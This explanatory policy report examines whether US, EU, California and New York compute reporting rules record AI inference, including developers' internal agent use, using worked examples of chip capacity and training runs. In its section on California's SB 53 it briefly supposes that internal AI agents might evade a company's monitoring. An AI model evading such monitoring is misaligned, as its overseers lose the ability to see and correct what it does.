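# Compute reporting rules and the missing record of AI inference use

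## Training, inference and installed capacity

Compute reporting rules require companies to tell a government what computing hardware they hold for artificial intelligence, or which very large models they are training on it. "Compute" means computing power. Governments began to write such rules in 2023 because hardware is easier to find and count than anything else that goes into an AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes this case at length. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone who has them can copy. The chips are physical goods from a very concentrated supply chain, and thousands of them together fill a large data centre and draw a great deal of power.

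Officials can learn from these reports how much hardware exists and how much computation was used to train certain models. The first rules were not meant to record how companies then run the finished models, for customers or for themselves.

### One chip, two kinds of work

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, its weights. Training is the computation that sets or changes the weights. Inference, also called serving, is running the trained model to produce outputs, whether for a paying customer or the company's own engineers.

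Training and inference use nearly the same arithmetic. Models process text as tokens, which PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) puts at roughly three to four characters each. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the usual approximations for the number of operations per token. Inference takes one pass through the model, which for a model with N weights is about 2N operations per token, in effect one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Training adds a second pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as many operations as the first, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. (Both formulas leave out the operations that relate each token to the ones before it, which increase with the length of the text.) An accelerator, a chip such as a GPU built for these multiplications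 and additions, can do either job.

The two formulas imply that running a model has taken about as much computation as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens in service as in training. A popular model keeps processing tokens after that point, but the figure in its training report does not change.

Companies routinely reassign chips between workloads. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic's share prospectus described a software layer that decides which workloads run on which chips, across hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and across several cloud providers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports one such shift, which followed OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to confine work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. Within the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI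 analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These were all research and training jobs, so the episode is evidence of how quickly chips can be reassigned, but not of a move from training to serving.

There are limits to this freedom. Cloud providers also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and the developer may have no power to pull those chips back for research, a complication that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) discusses. (Epoch AI is a research group that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who uses it.)

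### Capacity and work done

Reporting rules use both operations, which measure an amount of computation, and operations per second, which measure a rate. Confusing the two is like mistaking a car's top speed for the distance it has travelled.

The rest of this section uses one example. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, has a specified maximum of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so a company with 10,000 of them has an installed capacity of about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. If the company trains a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, the formula above gives a total of 6 × 10^24 operations. The run would take about three and a half days at the maximum speed. No real workload reaches that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The share of the maximum that a workload achieves is its utilisation. At 40 percent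 utilisation, the run takes just under nine days. If the company then switched off all its chips until the following year, its installed capacity would still be about 2 × 10^19 operations per second.

Two other units, accelerator-hours and tokens, are closer to the records that companies already keep. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator assigned to a workload for one hour, and the run in the example uses about 2.1 million of them. Cloud providers rent chips by the accelerator-hour. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Anthropic paid about $1.95 in 2024 for an hour of capacity equivalent to one H100. Accelerator-hours are easy to count, but a chip that sits idle for its hour counts the same as a busy one. Developers charge customers per million tokens, with separate prices for input and output text. Converting a token count to operations requires the size of the model, and converting operations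 to chips also requires the utilisation.

A model writes an answer one token at a time, and for each step the chips must fetch the weights from memory again. Memory speed then often matters more than arithmetic speed, and utilisation tends to be lower than in training. Capacity in operations per second is therefore a rather loose guide to how much inference a set of chips can deliver, and the two can grow at different rates. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put one year's growth in the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks through many steps) at 4.6 times, against 2.6 times for computing capacity, which is the only growth that an authority tracking just operations per second would have seen.

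### Why early rules looked for clusters

In training, many chips work on one set of weights. Several times a second, each chip processes its share of a batch of data, works out a small improvement to the weights, and passes the result to the others before they all go on. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that distance slows this exchange because every connection the data crosses adds a fixed delay, and longer routes have more connections. Developers have therefore built computing clusters, in which thousands of chips sit in one place and are joined by a very fast network.

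Inference does not need fast links between copies of a model, because each copy handles its requests independently. If a model is too big for one chip, the few or few dozen chips that hold a copy need fast links to each other, but they fit in one server or rack. An operator can therefore keep a thousand copies in one hall or spread them over twenty sites, with only one copy at some of them. EdgeCore, a data centre company, describes the commercial pattern as training where power is plentiful and running inference near cities, where users notice delay. Operators do not have to follow this pattern, and a training cluster can also serve customers well.

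The first reporting rules were designed around training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that existing instruments assume capability comes from a long, expensive computation in one location, and that the party to watch is the developer who owns or rents the machines. The US executive order of October 2023 applied its hardware threshold to machines in a single data centre connected by a fast network. This was sensible for a government worried about who could build the next very capable model, since few other places could have produced one. But it works badly for finding inference, because twenty sites that are each too small to report can together answer as many requests as one site that is large enough.

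Training is also becoming less tied to a single site. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a developer could spread a very large run over dozens of sites thousands of kilometres apart, joined by a purpose-built fibre network, without much increase in training time or construction cost. Training over the ordinary internet is further off. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI estimates that it is growing about twentyfold a year but considers it unlikely to reach frontier amounts of compute this decade. A rule that defines a cluster by its address may start to miss some training too, though this is the smaller problem for now.

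### Why governments might want inference data

Three reasons come up repeatedly, and they call for somewhat different data.

A training report describes a single model and doesn't show how many copies of it are running. As Sastry and colleagues point out, a developer can run many copies once the model is finished. A few hundred copies of a capable model are a research tool, but several million are closer to a workforce, with consequences for employment and for the scale of any misuse. Hardware alone gives only a wide range of estimates. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if they are based on frontier models, or billions if they are based on efficient open ones. The actual number will depend on how the owners of that memory use it.

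More inference can also make a model more capable, since models often do better when they can reason at greater length or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a capability that would take 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses more inference. If the real trade-off is anywhere near that favourable, a threshold based only on training will miss some systems comparable to those it catches.

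The second reason, internal use, has become much more pressing in 2026. Inference that a developer runs for its own research produces no sales record, yet it may speed up the development of the next model. OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Before June, the ratio was below one. At the prices OpenAI charges outsiders, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Epoch AI found in October that this spending had recently been doubling about once a month.

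This is good evidence that internal use is large and growing at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence of how the company uses its hardware. The figures are in dollars and workdays, they cover most but not all internal agent use, and OpenAI chose which to publish. No one could work out from them how many accelerators the agents occupied. OpenAI itself argues that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves AI.

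The last reason is electricity and water. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), examines both. According to a summary in UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), inference accounts for 80 to 90 percent of AI's energy use once a model is in service. ChatGPT alone answers an estimated 2.5 billion prompts a day and uses some 383 gigawatt-hours a year, or about 0.4 watt-hours a prompt. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours in total. The water footprint of a year of ChatGPT's electricity would meet the minimum domestic needs of about 500,000 people in Sub-Saharan Africa.

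A count of requests would not be enough to produce such estimates, because requests vary widely in energy use. A typical chat query takes about 200 times the energy of a simple text classification, and generating an image takes about 1,450 times. The UN University asks for disclosure in standard units that covers both training and inference. An environmental regulator could make good use of metered electricity data by site and type of work, and might not need to know which model was running. Someone trying to count copies of a model or follow internal research would need mainly that information.

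### How much computation goes to inference

OpenAI is the best-documented case. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes from reported figures that the company split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference for its products. For 2024, Epoch AI attributes $1.8 billion of about $5.8 billion in compute spending to inference, a little under a third. It attributes $3 billion to training and $1 billion to research. According to the press reports Epoch AI relies on, Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on R&D in 2025, so inference made up about 40 percent of the total.

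Half is a reasonable estimate of inference's share of a large developer's compute in 2025, though it is probably low if all inference is counted. Epoch AI's inference category for OpenAI covers serving products. The agents that OpenAI's researchers run also use inference, but that compute may well be counted as research. The large training runs that reporting rules target make up a minority of research and development compute. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for about 12 percent of it at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, excluding its video models, and describes that ratio as close to OpenAI's. Most of the remainder goes to experiments and other research.

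Estimates of inference's share across the whole industry disagree badly. Knight (2026), in *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*, attributes the two-thirds figure to Positron AI, a company that sells inference servers. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* projects that inference will pass half of all AI compute only by 2030. The UN University's figure of 80 to 90 percent is a share of energy. Some of the spread comes from definitions, since a "workload" might be a job, a chip, a kilowatt or a dollar. The rest comes from the lack of any common record against which to test the claims.

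Suppose the company with 10,000 H100s accurately reports its capacity and its training run. The authority then knows the hardware's maximum rate and how the chips were used for nine days of the year. The two reports would be the same whether the company left the chips idle for the other 356 days or used them to train models too small to report, answer questions from the public, or run agents on its own research. Anyone drafting or judging a reporting rule therefore needs to ask what an official could learn about use from a report of capacity or a report of training.

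## What the 2023 US order and the 2024 Commerce proposals would have recorded

Anyone with the text of a reporting rule can test it for the gap between capacity and use. Five questions are enough:

1. What event or condition makes a report due?
2. What quantity goes into the report, and in what unit?
3. Who has to file it?
4. How often?
5. If the same hardware moves from training to inference and nothing else changes, does any entry in the report change?

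Most of these questions apply to any disclosure rule, but the one about a change of use is specific to AI hardware. It is not enough for a company's reports to change when a training run ends. A rule records inference only if an official could tell from the reports whether a cluster is serving a model or sitting idle.

The company in the earlier example, with 10,000 H100s, would have fallen below the US thresholds of 2023 and 2024. Suppose instead that a company has 60,000 H100s in one building, with links of 400 gigabits per second between the machines. Its installed capacity is about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation it could complete a training run of about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 30 days. It then spends the other eleven months of the year serving the model.

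### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 created separate duties for holders of very large computing clusters and for developers of very capable models.

The order required companies, individuals and other organisations that acquire, develop or possess a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power. It left the definition of such a cluster to the Secretary of Commerce but supplied an interim one. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were "transitively connected" by network links of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI", which is roughly the 8-bit speed of 50,000 H100s. "Transitively connected"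 means that if machine A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster.

The words "for training AI" describe what the chips could do, regardless of how they were used. A cluster that had only ever served a chatbot would still have counted if its chips could train at that rate. An operator whose chips were designed purely for inference might have argued that they had no training capacity, and the order doesn't settle the point. So the government would have learned about some inference hardware, but only its location and maximum speed.

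Developers of "potential dual-use foundation models" had to supply information "on an ongoing basis". Such models are, roughly, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. In the interim, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to report their training and development activities, who owned and held the weights, how they protected those activities and the weights, and the results of red-team testing, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

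Of these entries, the one on possession of the weights comes closest to covering inference. Running a model requires a copy of its weights, so officials could have learned from a full answer which companies were able to run it, but not whether any of them was doing so or on how many chips.

Section 4.2 also did not require companies to report which cluster trained each model, so officials would have had no standard way to subtract a company's reported training from its reported capacity and ask what the rest was used for.

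The order's definition of AI, which comes from an existing statute, covers systems that "use model inference to formulate options for information or action", and its opening principles mention "post-deployment performance monitoring". The reporting duties include neither idea.

The company with 60,000 H100s would therefore have reported a building, its location and its capacity of about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, along with its training run, security measures and test results. When it switched the chips to inference, the location and capacity would have stayed the same, and the company would have added no new entry. The order set no interval for cluster reports, so it is unclear how often the company would have had to confirm the location and capacity.

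The Commerce Department began collecting information before it had a rule. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, the department issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The survey is known mainly from the department's own account in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. By that account, the survey covered the requirements of section 4.2(a), which include nothing on inference. The law bars the department from publishing information from such surveys unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence, so outsiders cannot check whether any question went beyond those requirements.

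### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024 the department proposed to turn the one-off survey into an ongoing reporting requirement. It would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (with their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to notify the department of two kinds of "applicable activities", whether under way or planned within six months: training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. The department planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

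The department's definition of a cluster was narrower than the order's in one respect and broader in another. It raised the network threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, which would have excluded clusters with slower links, but it dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. Three buildings of 20,000 H100s each, with fast enough connections between them, would have fallen outside the order's definition but within the new one. How far apart the buildings could be is less certain. The preamble refers to "networking", while the regulatory text refers to "data center networking", which a company might have read as excluding a long-distance link between cities.

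Neither change makes much difference to inference, which a company could spread over three sites with only ordinary connections between them. Each site would then hold about 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and none would meet the definition. A single hall of any size could also fall outside the definition if its operator built it for serving and spent less on the network.

The proposal was more precise than the order about how to count operations. It would have counted a multiplication combined with an addition as two operations, the convention behind the 2N formula for inference. It would also have required companies to leave out sparsity, a chip feature that skips some multiplications by zero and can double the advertised speed. But it did not specify a number format, even though an H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

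#### What the quarterly notices would have contained

Notices would have been due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each identifying the applicable activities planned for the following six months. The preamble also includes activities from the quarter just ended, but the regulatory text covers only planned activities. Such a system would have recorded mostly plans. A rule meant to record use would need to require reports on past activity, because a workload can't be metered before it runs.

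A company that had filed a notice of applicable activities but had nothing new to report would have had to send an "affirmation of no applicable activities" in each of the next seven quarters. After that, it could have stopped filing until it had something new to declare.

Under these rules, the company with 60,000 H100s would have declared in its January notice that it would take delivery of the cluster and train its model in the spring. Its July notice would perhaps have repeated both, based on the preamble's wording. From July onwards, the cluster only served the model, and the company planned no purchases or further large runs. In October, it would therefore have affirmed that it had no applicable activities, even though 60,000 chips were answering requests around the clock. It would have sent six more such emails and then stopped reporting.

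This result depends on the phrase "coming into possession of", which describes an event. The order, which used "possess", and the preamble to the proposed rule both describe a continuing state. The department may well have meant to create a continuing duty and drafted it badly. On that reading, the company would have confirmed to officials each quarter that it still held the cluster, but the notice would not have shown whether the cluster was in service or in storage.

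A leading developer is a less extreme case, since it is nearly always buying chips or planning another training run. It would have sent a substantive notice every quarter, and the department could have followed its purchases and training schedule quite closely. The notices still would not have covered the inference it ran between those events.

#### The definition of training

The Commerce Department defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and gave pre-training and fine-tuning as examples. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and fine-tuning adjusts the model afterwards. The definition does not cover ordinary serving, which means running a trained model for users.

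The definition probably covers some inference in one case, reinforcement learning. In this form of training, the model generates many answers, a scoring system grades them, and the developer's software changes the weights to favour the better ones. Generating the answers is the same computation as serving, but because it is part of how the model learns, a company would have had good reason to count it towards the 10^26 operations. The company would have reported it as part of a training total, with no separate figure.

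Other cases are less clear, such as a developer running one model for months to write training text for another. The second model learns from that text, but it is doubtful whether generating the text is part of the "process" by which it learns. The proposal doesn't address this, and the answer could have moved a great deal of computation into or out of the count.

#### The follow-up questions and their cost

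The notice itself was to be little more than an alert. Once a company had declared an applicable activity, the department would have sent it questions, to be answered within 30 days. The department could return an incomplete answer for correction within 14 days, and could ask for clarifications within seven. The regulatory text sets out four topics:

- activities related to training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, and the protection of the training process
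- ownership, possession and protection of the weights
- the results of red-team testing, and the measures taken in response
- other information on the safety and reliability of these models, or on "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security"

The order required holders of a cluster to report its location and total computing power, but neither item appears in this list or in the provisions on the notice. The department presumably intended to ask for them in its instructions. As written, the regulation did not specify any quantity for a company to report about its hardware.

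The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It estimated that reporting would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly 80 hours a quarter. The department also judged that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so nearly all inference at the time ran on models that no one would have had to report.

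### Whether the department could have asked about inference anyway

Under the proposed rule, the department's questions "must address, but may not be limited to" the four topics. An official could therefore have added a question about how many accelerator-hours each company spent on serving, and the company would have had to answer.

The legal basis supports this reading. The Commerce Department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the President powers to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. Section 705 lets the President require reports and record-keeping from any person, and inspect that person's books, where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether the industrial base can support national defence. Presidents have delegated it to the department, which uses it to survey industries that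 matter to the military.

According to the Federal Register notice, those surveys normally include questions on production and on "technology and service capabilities". Questions about how much inference a company can supply, and how much its customers already use, would fit under either heading. The department's reasons for the rule are also consistent with asking about inference. Officials wanted to know whether dual-use models would be available to defence companies, which have little use for a model if no one has enough chips to run it at the scale required. They also wanted to prepare for adversaries' use of such models.

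The department very probably had the power to ask, then. But it could only have sent questions after a notice of applicable activities. A company that had finished buying and training, and was now only serving, would have sent affirmations, and an affirmation did not open the way to questions under the rule. The department would have lost its opening in just the period when the cluster's whole output was inference. (It could still have issued a separate survey under the Act, as it had in January 2024, but it needed no new rule for that.)

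The proposal also contained no requirement to keep records of workloads, no unit for reporting them and no definition of inference. One company might have replied in tokens, another in dollars and a third in a percentage of its fleet, and an official could not have added these together or compared one quarter with the next. The Defense Production Act would have allowed the department to require workload records, but the department did not propose to do so.

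There is also no sign that officials planned to use the open-ended wording to ask about inference. The preamble explains at some length why the government needed to know about development plans, safety tests and cybersecurity, but it contains no request for data on how much companies run their models. Open-ended wording is useful for matters that nobody foresaw, but a specific field in the form is a better way to collect data on a matter that is already known.

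### The January 2024 proposal on cloud providers

Cloud companies know who is renting their machines, which a cluster report leaves out. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security on 29 January 2024, would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large models.

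#### Who counts as a customer

The proposal covers "infrastructure as a service". The bureau defined this as a product that provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources, on which the customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". A foreign company that rents a thousand accelerators and installs its own software is a customer under this definition, whether it uses them to train a model or to serve one.

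A foreign company that sends prompts to a model hosted by someone else chooses the text but uses the host's software. As worded, the definition does not treat this as infrastructure as a service, so the proposal would not have covered the great majority of people and businesses who use AI models. The preamble makes this slightly less clear, because there the bureau described the definition as covering every service in which a customer contracts with a third party for access to hardware, and invited comments on which products belong.

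The rules also applied only to foreign customers. An account was exempt once the provider had established that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. OpenAI and Anthropic are US companies, so the inference they run on rented hardware, for their users or their own research, would normally have been exempt. The rules were limited to foreign customers because the bureau relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which deals with threats from abroad, and on the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015.

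#### What the providers would have recorded

The provider would have had to obtain each foreign customer's name, address, locations of use, means of payment, email address and telephone number. It would also have had to record the IP addresses from which the customer reached or administered the account, with the date and time of each access, and keep all this information for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The log of access times is the closest any of the three US texts comes to a record of use. An investigator could have used it to see that a customer logged in on a particular night, but not whether the customer's chips spent the following month serving a model, training one or doing nothing.

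Providers would have kept the customer records themselves. Each year, they would have sent the government a certification of how they checked identities, along with the number of their customers, a description of their services and customer bases abroad, a list of their foreign resellers and the number of accounts they could not verify. They would also have had to describe their tools for detecting large training runs. They would not have had to report how much computing of any kind their customers used.

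The training report was more detailed. It was due within 15 days of a "covered transaction", or of the provider's learning of one, and it had to include:

- the identity of the foreign customer
- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- the expected start and completion dates
- the model of the main accelerators
- the customer's cybersecurity practices, including thefts of weights in the previous four years

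Foreign resellers had to send the same information to the US provider, which then had 30 days from the transaction to pass it on. The department was to set the qualifying model size later, in separate interpretive rules. Until then, the order's interim test required both a model of more than 10^26 operations and a cluster that met the single-site definition.

Of the three texts, only this one would have required a figure for work done. The bureau asked for an estimate of operations and for start and end dates, which is quite close to what an inference report would need, but it asked only where a model "learns from data" and only in advance.

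Under the proposal, a transaction would have become reportable if a later development meant that it could lead to a covered training run, even if the original arrangement would not have. The bureau gave the example of a US company that trains a model for a foreign client and realises partway through that the model will meet the technical conditions. The same provision would have applied to a foreign customer who rented chips to serve a model and then decided to train a very large one. Providers would have had to correct reports that were inaccurate when filed, but not to report that training had ended or that a customer had switched from training to serving a model or some other use.

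The regulatory text ties reports to transactions that result or could result in training, and its list of prohibited acts refers back to those reports. One sentence in the preamble's discussion of penalties seems to go further. There, the bureau called it a violation to withhold information about a transaction that might result in a customer "obtaining or using" a large model. Taken literally, "using" would include inference, but a preamble explains a rule and does not impose duties. The bureau also reserved the right to request more information about national security risks, but, as in the September proposal, only after it received a report of training.

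In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported customer identification but advised the bureau to hold back the provisions on monitoring AI models until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary rules. If the bureau had followed this advice, providers would have collected the names of foreign customers but no information about what those customers computed.

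### What became of the order and the proposals

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. By then the Commerce Department had issued its survey but had finalised neither proposal, so no company had to send a quarterly notice under the September rule or a training report under the cloud rule.

Neither proposal has since become final, and there is no known notice formally withdrawing either. In March 2025, two months after the revocation, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a public database of AI laws, still listed the cloud rule as proposed and not enacted. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* covers the department's rulemaking from November 2025 to October 2026. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a digest of the department's agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis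 & Rosenberg, includes neither proposal among the rules due within a year, longer-term work, completed rules or withdrawn rules. The firm selected rules that affect international trade, so its list could have omitted a withdrawal. Both proposals are most likely dormant.

The revocation affected the legal basis of each proposal differently. The September proposal took its instructions and thresholds from the revoked order, but its power to compel answers came from the Defense Production Act, a statute that a president cannot repeal by revoking an order. As long as Congress keeps section 705 in force, this administration or a later one could send AI companies another survey that includes a question about inference. The cloud proposal's training reports also depended on the revoked order. Its customer identification rules come from Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which the revocation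 did not affect, so the department could in principle revive those rules without the training reports.

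## Whether rules on models and chips since 2025 record inference

The rules that followed the 2023 order and the 2024 proposals mostly apply to models or chip shipments, and few cover computing clusters. Several also govern models after release by requiring developers to assess risks, report accidents or deny certain customers access. But a law can impose such requirements without recording how much inference a model performs.

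The example is again the company with 60,000 H100s, which trains a model for one month and serves it for eleven. Its training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations exceeds every training threshold discussed below. Suppose that the model has one trillion weights and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which gives that total under the 6ND formula, and that the company earns several billion dollars a year.

### The EU's training threshold and reach criteria

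The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models present "systemic risk". Under the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" required for this classification once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total, a tenth of the US figure. The European Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

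The example company's total is twelve times this threshold. Further training of the model would raise that total, but eleven months of answering customers would add nothing to it.

The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent in capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment that includes the number of business and end users. Annex XIII, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the criteria. One is a high impact on the EU market "due to its reach", which the law presumes when at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to the model. Another is the number of registered end users.

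These reach criteria are the closest the Act comes to a measure of use, but they count accounts. If 10,000 businesses each process a million tokens a month, the example model performs about 2 × 10^22 operations for them, and if each processes a billion, it performs about 2 × 10^25. Both cases have 10,000 business users, and the count would be the same if half of them had signed up and never come back, because the presumption depends on the model being available to them. Inference that a developer runs for its own research hardly affects the count. The criteria are meant to help the Commission decide whether to designate a model, and they don't require anyone to report user numbers regularly.

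The Commission could improve on this without a new law. Article 52(4) empowers it to amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating the criteria" (quoted in myctrl.tools, *Article 52.4*), which arguably allows it to add a criterion based on tokens processed. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has shown some interest in the subject by publishing an external study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). But a new criterion would only tell officials what to consider, and they would still need a reporting duty to obtain the figures.

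### What the EU's documentation form asks about inference

The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way of meeting that duty, and companies that sign it commit to recording at least the information listed in a standard form. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the underlying rules have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

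The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has an entry for the "benchmarked amount of computation used for inference", which the provider reports in operations, to at least two significant figures. The provider chooses a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and describes the task and the hardware used for the measurement.

For the company in the example, the 2N formula gives 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so the entry for 100,000 tokens would be 2.0 × 10^17. Suppose customers use the model for one trillion tokens in its first month of service and 20 trillion a month by the end of the year. The computation rises from 2 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 operations a month, but the entry is still 2.0 × 10^17. Nobody can calculate the total computation from the entry without also knowing how many tokens the model processed.

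The figure would still be useful to an authority that had a count of tokens. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so multiplying tokens by twice the total number of weights would overstate the computation. A measured figure avoids that error if the benchmark resembles real use. But each provider picks its own task, and the computation a token requires depends partly on how much text comes before it, so two providers' figures may not be comparable.

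The form covers training in much more detail, with entries for total operations, energy in megawatt-hours and duration, including the number of "hardware days" for each type of chip. A hardware day is 24 accelerator-hours. The example company would report 1.8 million H100-days for its month of training. Its eleven months of serving would take about another 20 million, for which the form has no entry. European officials have already settled on a suitable unit for reporting work done, but they apply it only to training.

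This is probably because the inference entry was meant to help estimate energy use. The law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the relevant part of the form as "Energy consumption (during training and inference)". Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that providers who do not know a model's energy consumption can base the figure on the computing resources used. Operations per task are a reasonable start for comparing the efficiency of models. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) finds that environmental rules concentrate on training, and it calls for transparency on inference consumption as well.

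Signatories also keep the form on file rather than submitting it regularly. They must update it when the information in it changes, and AKD notes that they keep old versions for ten years after release. Gaining customers doesn't change any entry, so it doesn't require an update. The Commission's AI Office sees the form only if it asks, and it must give a legal basis and request only the items strictly necessary for its task. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. The part of the form headed "Use" covers the provider's usage policy and a description of intended uses, but contains no numbers.

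### California and New York: internal use

US states have gone further than the EU form on one point, internal use. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

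A frontier developer must publish a report on each model it releases, giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines by events such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The report is due at release, before there is any public use to measure, and the developer must publish a new one only when it releases another model or substantially modifies this one.

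A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risks from using its own frontier models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. This is one of the few duties anywhere that gives officials regular information about inference with no outside customer. However, the summaries cover risk, so one could describe in detail how agents might evade the company's monitoring without stating how many agents there were.

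OpenAI's ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays more than tripled over the summer of 2026. If the company's assessors had judged the risk to be the same before and after that rise, two such summaries could have reported that judgment without mentioning the growth and still complied with the law.

The California legislature treated the amount of internal use as relevant. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they review their risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". But the law does not define "extensively" or require any figure that would let officials judge whether a company's internal use is extensive.

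The lack of usage figures also makes the law's incident reports harder to interpret. Developers must report critical safety incidents, and the official form must cover whether an incident was associated with internal use. If a developer files three reports in one quarter and six in the next, its model may have become more dangerous, or the developer may have run twice as much inference with the same rate of incidents. An official would need a measure of use to tell which.

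None of this information on internal use is public. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The same trade secret objections would apply more strongly to an inference report, because it would contain actual quantities.

#### New York's power to ask for more

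New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final amendment to 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's definitions, including both thresholds, and requires the same quarterly summary of risks from internal use. A developer needs the agreement of a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services to use a different schedule, whereas in California it only has to notify the state in writing.

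New York also prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement. The Act requires the statement to include the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but nothing about hardware or inference. Developers need to renew it only every two years unless ownership or other reported information changes.

The statement must, however, "contain all the information required by the office". A separate section authorises the office to consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Together, these provisions give the office a fairly good basis for issuing a regulation that adds a quarterly inference figure. A developer might object that the Act's examples, such as information after an incident and the sharing of safety plans, all concern managing risk. But the Act describes its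 examples as "including but not limited to", which supports the office's case, and the office could add that an incident count means little without a measure of use.

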